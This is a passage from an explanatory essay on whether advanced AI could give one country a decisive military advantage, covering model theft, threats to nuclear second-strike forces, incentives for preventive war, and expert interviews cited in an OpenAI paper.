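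Weisiger first argues that an unpredictable commander gives the enemy no pattern to exploit, just as nobody can reliably beat a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses at random. His military example is Germany's conquest of France in 1940, which depended on a deception that the French and British might have recognised in time. AGI might have found the best gamble, he writes, but it would still have been a gamble. Yet the gamble succeeded, which weakens his argument. An AI that found better gambles more often could win wars without being certain of the result.

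*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) describes how better planning could bring a sudden advantage. All four authors work at OpenAI, which sells AI to governments and has an interest in how important they think it is. The paper considers a trap that looks attractive to a planner who can't see far enough ahead. If a supply route becomes a dead end at the seventh move, a planner who can see only six moves ahead will take it, while an opponent who can see seven can set the trap. Seeing one more move changes the outcome, although improving from five moves to six made no difference. In war, however, the enemy hides its forces and events interrupt plans, so a computer may not know which moves are possible.

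Weisiger also argues that no amount of intelligence can overcome a well-prepared defence by reasoning alone. Defenders can spread out, hide and give up ground to gain time. They would concentrate on destroying whatever gave the leader in AI its advantage, so the leader would have to keep replacing its most important machines. Aschenbrenner would answer that robot factories could supply them, but the leader would have to build those factories first. Until it did, the war might depend on the machines that both sides already had.

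Weisiger thinks cyber operations are the area where AGI is most likely to far outperform people. But Russia, a capable cyber power with every reason to use its full arsenal, has not disabled Ukrainian society. He adds that AI would have no reliable way into computers kept off outside networks. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, did reach isolated computers at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, probably on USB drives. But the attackers needed long preparation and a way to get the worm into the building, so superior AI alone might not be enough.

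Winning the fighting might not bring the political result the leader wants either. Weisiger notes that the United States had far more military power than it needed to overthrow the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the kind of government it preferred. He expects AI propaganda to have similar limits, because people who suspect a message comes from an enemy machine may resist more strongly.

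Weisiger's strongest points concern a war in which both sides still use broadly similar weapons, so they are less persuasive against Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which one side is decades ahead in nearly everything. Even well-prepared trenches would be little use against weapons their builders could not have imagined. In that extreme case, it matters more whether the leader could stay so far ahead and whether the rival had nuclear weapons.

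### Theft and sabotage

A rival that stole the leader's model could start the same acceleration without having to develop the model. *Against racing to AGI* cites a five-level scale of computer security, where a company at level five could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Leading AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and according to the paper, quick fixes over a few months probably could not raise them to four or five.

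Aschenbrenner called it "trivial" for China to infiltrate American laboratories, and in June 2024 he warned that the United States would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. His claim that a short lead could be decisive therefore depends on much better security than he thought American companies had. He also feared that China, with a stolen model and less caution, might move through the acceleration faster than the United States.

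One theft might not be enough for a rival to catch up. If the rival in the earlier example used theft to cut its delay from four months to one, at month 12 it would still be behind by about four and a half years of research at the old pace.

Rivals could instead slow the leader down through sabotage, such as corrupting a training run with malware or destroying a data centre with missiles. The paper predicts that states will consider both if they believe a rival is about to gain control over them, and it questions whether any country could reliably prevent an attack by a strong adversary. Iran already bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. The effect of such an attack on an advanced AI project would depend on whether its owner kept copies of the models and enough computing power elsewhere.

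### Whether AI could prevent nuclear retaliation

A nuclear power deters attack through its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after an enemy strikes first. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, the Carnegie Endowment's Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed how AI might threaten that ability. An attacker could destroy the weapons, cut the links between leaders and their forces, or shoot down the missiles that survived.

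| Target | How AI could help the attacker | What would make it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Combine faint signals from thousands of sensors | Huge oceans, background noise and recorded decoy sounds |
| Mobile missile launchers | Recognise launchers in satellite images and other data | Nets, tunnels, decoys and faster vehicles |
| Command networks | Find and exploit software flaws | No way to test the attack on the real network |
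| Missiles in flight | Improve tracking and help build more interceptors | A visible build-up that the rival can answer |

Launchers are much easier to find than submarines. Armies parade launchers in public, so the attacker has images for training its software, and AI could greatly reduce the area it needs to search. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

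Future science might weaken these protections. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up research on undersea sensors tenfold from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at today's rate. Sensor technology would then be about fifty years ahead of where planners now expect it to be when the last Columbia-class missile submarine retires. They present this as an illustration, not a forecast, and experts disagree about its premise. Pruet and colleagues quote the head of Microsoft, who wants to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25, and Kapoor and Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science down by making flawed theories more useful.

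Even a much better search for submarines might leave an attacker with too much risk. Suppose a nuclear power has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the attacker destroys all ten only about 60% of the time. At 99% for each submarine, the figure rises to about 90%, leaving about a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives with its missiles.

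A first strike that was 95% effective would also be a gamble. If it destroyed 95% of 300 warheads, the rival would have 15 left. If it instead had a 95% chance of destroying every warhead, the attacker would face a one-in-twenty risk of retaliation. Lalwani and Winter-Levy add that nobody can rehearse such an attack against the real target. A president would have to trust that an untested system had identified every decoy, then launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons.

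They consider an attack on command networks the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. AI cannot destroy a bunker 700 metres underground, but the bunker needs a connection to the missiles. Some states have prepared for losing that connection. British submarine commanders, for example, carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions for what to do if the government has been destroyed, so an attacker who cut off communications from London could still face retaliation.

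These obstacles would remain if AI progressed very fast, but a rival might have less time to strengthen its defences. Winter-Levy says the danger depends on whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt, which is the same comparison used in the window test. Rivals would see a new missile defence system or a network of sensors across the ocean, and could respond. But they might not notice the window opening if the United States began to analyse its existing satellite data much better.

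Nuclear retaliation therefore strongly limits a decisive strategic advantage, but it protects a state less well in smaller disputes. Lalwani and Winter-Levy argue that nuclear powers can resist pressure over their territory or the survival of their governments because they would risk nuclear war over either. They might not take that risk over a distant island or an ally's border. The state leading in AI could still win a war over one of these before its rival caught up, and the result could be decisive in the narrower sense used here. The American atomic monopoly also suggests that a state with an unmatched weapon won't necessarily be willing to use it.

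### When the weaker side has reason to strike first

The belief that one country will soon gain a decisive lead can cause a war even if it is wrong. Pruet and colleagues explain this with two countries, one ahead in AI and one permanently behind. The leader can race ahead or agree to keep the two sides roughly equal, and the weaker country can wait or attack the leader's AI programme.

In their gradual case, AI's benefits grow steadily with more resources. The weaker country loses something by falling behind, but not enough to justify a war. In their abrupt case, the leader soon gains a decisive advantage, and the weaker country may suffer more by waiting than by attacking. In both cases, the leader has reason to protect its position because AI is valuable even without a military use.

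A simplified version of the weaker country's choice shows why beliefs matter. Let p be the chance it sees of the leader gaining dominance, D the harm if that happens, q the chance that an attack prevents it, and W the cost of the resulting war. Attacking looks better than waiting if

q × p × D > W.

Suppose the weaker country's attack has a 60% chance of success and the war would do 30 units of harm to it. In the gradual case, falling behind does 20 units of harm, so even a country certain of falling behind would lose more by attacking. In the abrupt case, being dominated does 100 units of harm, and attacking looks better once the country thinks domination is more than 50% likely. This is true even if the technology would not work, because the government only has to believe that it probably will.

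The same calculation shows what could discourage an attack. Secure nuclear weapons limit the harm the leader can do later, so they reduce D. Spreading an AI project across many sites makes an attack less likely to succeed. A country that expects to catch up by copying or stealing the leader's models has less reason to risk war than the permanently weaker country in OpenAI's example.

Katzke and Futerman think a preventive attack could be rational even between nuclear powers. The weaker side might hope that a cyber attack or conventional strike on data centres and chip factories would lead only to a limited war. Having this non-nuclear option could make an attack more likely, because the risk of full-scale retaliation would seem lower. In their view, a country racing for superintelligence could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project,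 or believed they could win the race themselves.

They point out that supporters of an American lead give rivals reasons to worry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991". Officials in Beijing or Moscow might take that as a plan to keep their countries permanently weaker.

Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, identify several conditions that could make preventive war more or less likely. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, summarises their conclusion as saying that such a war could happen "if people believe in powerful AI". Weisiger, a sceptic, similarly expects military AI to destabilise relations between states only if leaders accept exaggerated claims about how quickly it will change war.

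Experts disagree on how governments should reduce the danger. Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang have proposed that great powers deter dangerous AI projects by threatening to attack them. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticises this approach and prefers mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience, along with ways to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down. Katzke and Futerman want an agreement not to build superintelligence, with inspections to check compliance. Inspectors would have to detect secret work in data centres, and OpenAI's paper treats as an open question whether AI could make major discoveries there without outsiders noticing.

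### What security leaders told OpenAI

OpenAI's authors interviewed senior figures in security, science and economics for their paper. They thank 18 people by name, including Richard Danzig, retired General H. R. McMaster, the directors of RAND and Los Alamos National Laboratory, and OpenAI's own chief economist. The paper quotes only a few of them and doesn't report how many held each view, so it gives a better sense of the range of opinion than of how common each view was.

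The interviewees disagreed about what matters most. Pat Fitch, a deputy director at Los Alamos, said that "the most important thing is to get there first" so that a country can turn AI into real advances as fast as possible. He thought the country that used AI to put fusion power on the grid or build a $500 electric car could own the world economy. Danzig thought the military effect would depend mainly on how well armed forces absorbed the technology. He compared a force that could not absorb it to someone at a feast with a jaw wired shut.

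Neil Thompson, who studies the economics of technology at MIT, described a third possibility. He said that if AI could make scientific discoveries, innovations might appear in new places all over the world and upset the balance of power. No single country would then have every breakthrough, and a state that expected to lead might face unfamiliar weapons from several other countries.

None of the people interviewed was confident of predicting what would happen. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, said that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. The authors want AI companies to work more closely with governments to resolve such uncertainties, which would also give companies like OpenAI more influence over security policy. Even so, they conclude cautiously that neither scientists nor defence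 officials yet know whether AI will provide a decisive advantage, and that governments may be mistaking their own inaction for stability.
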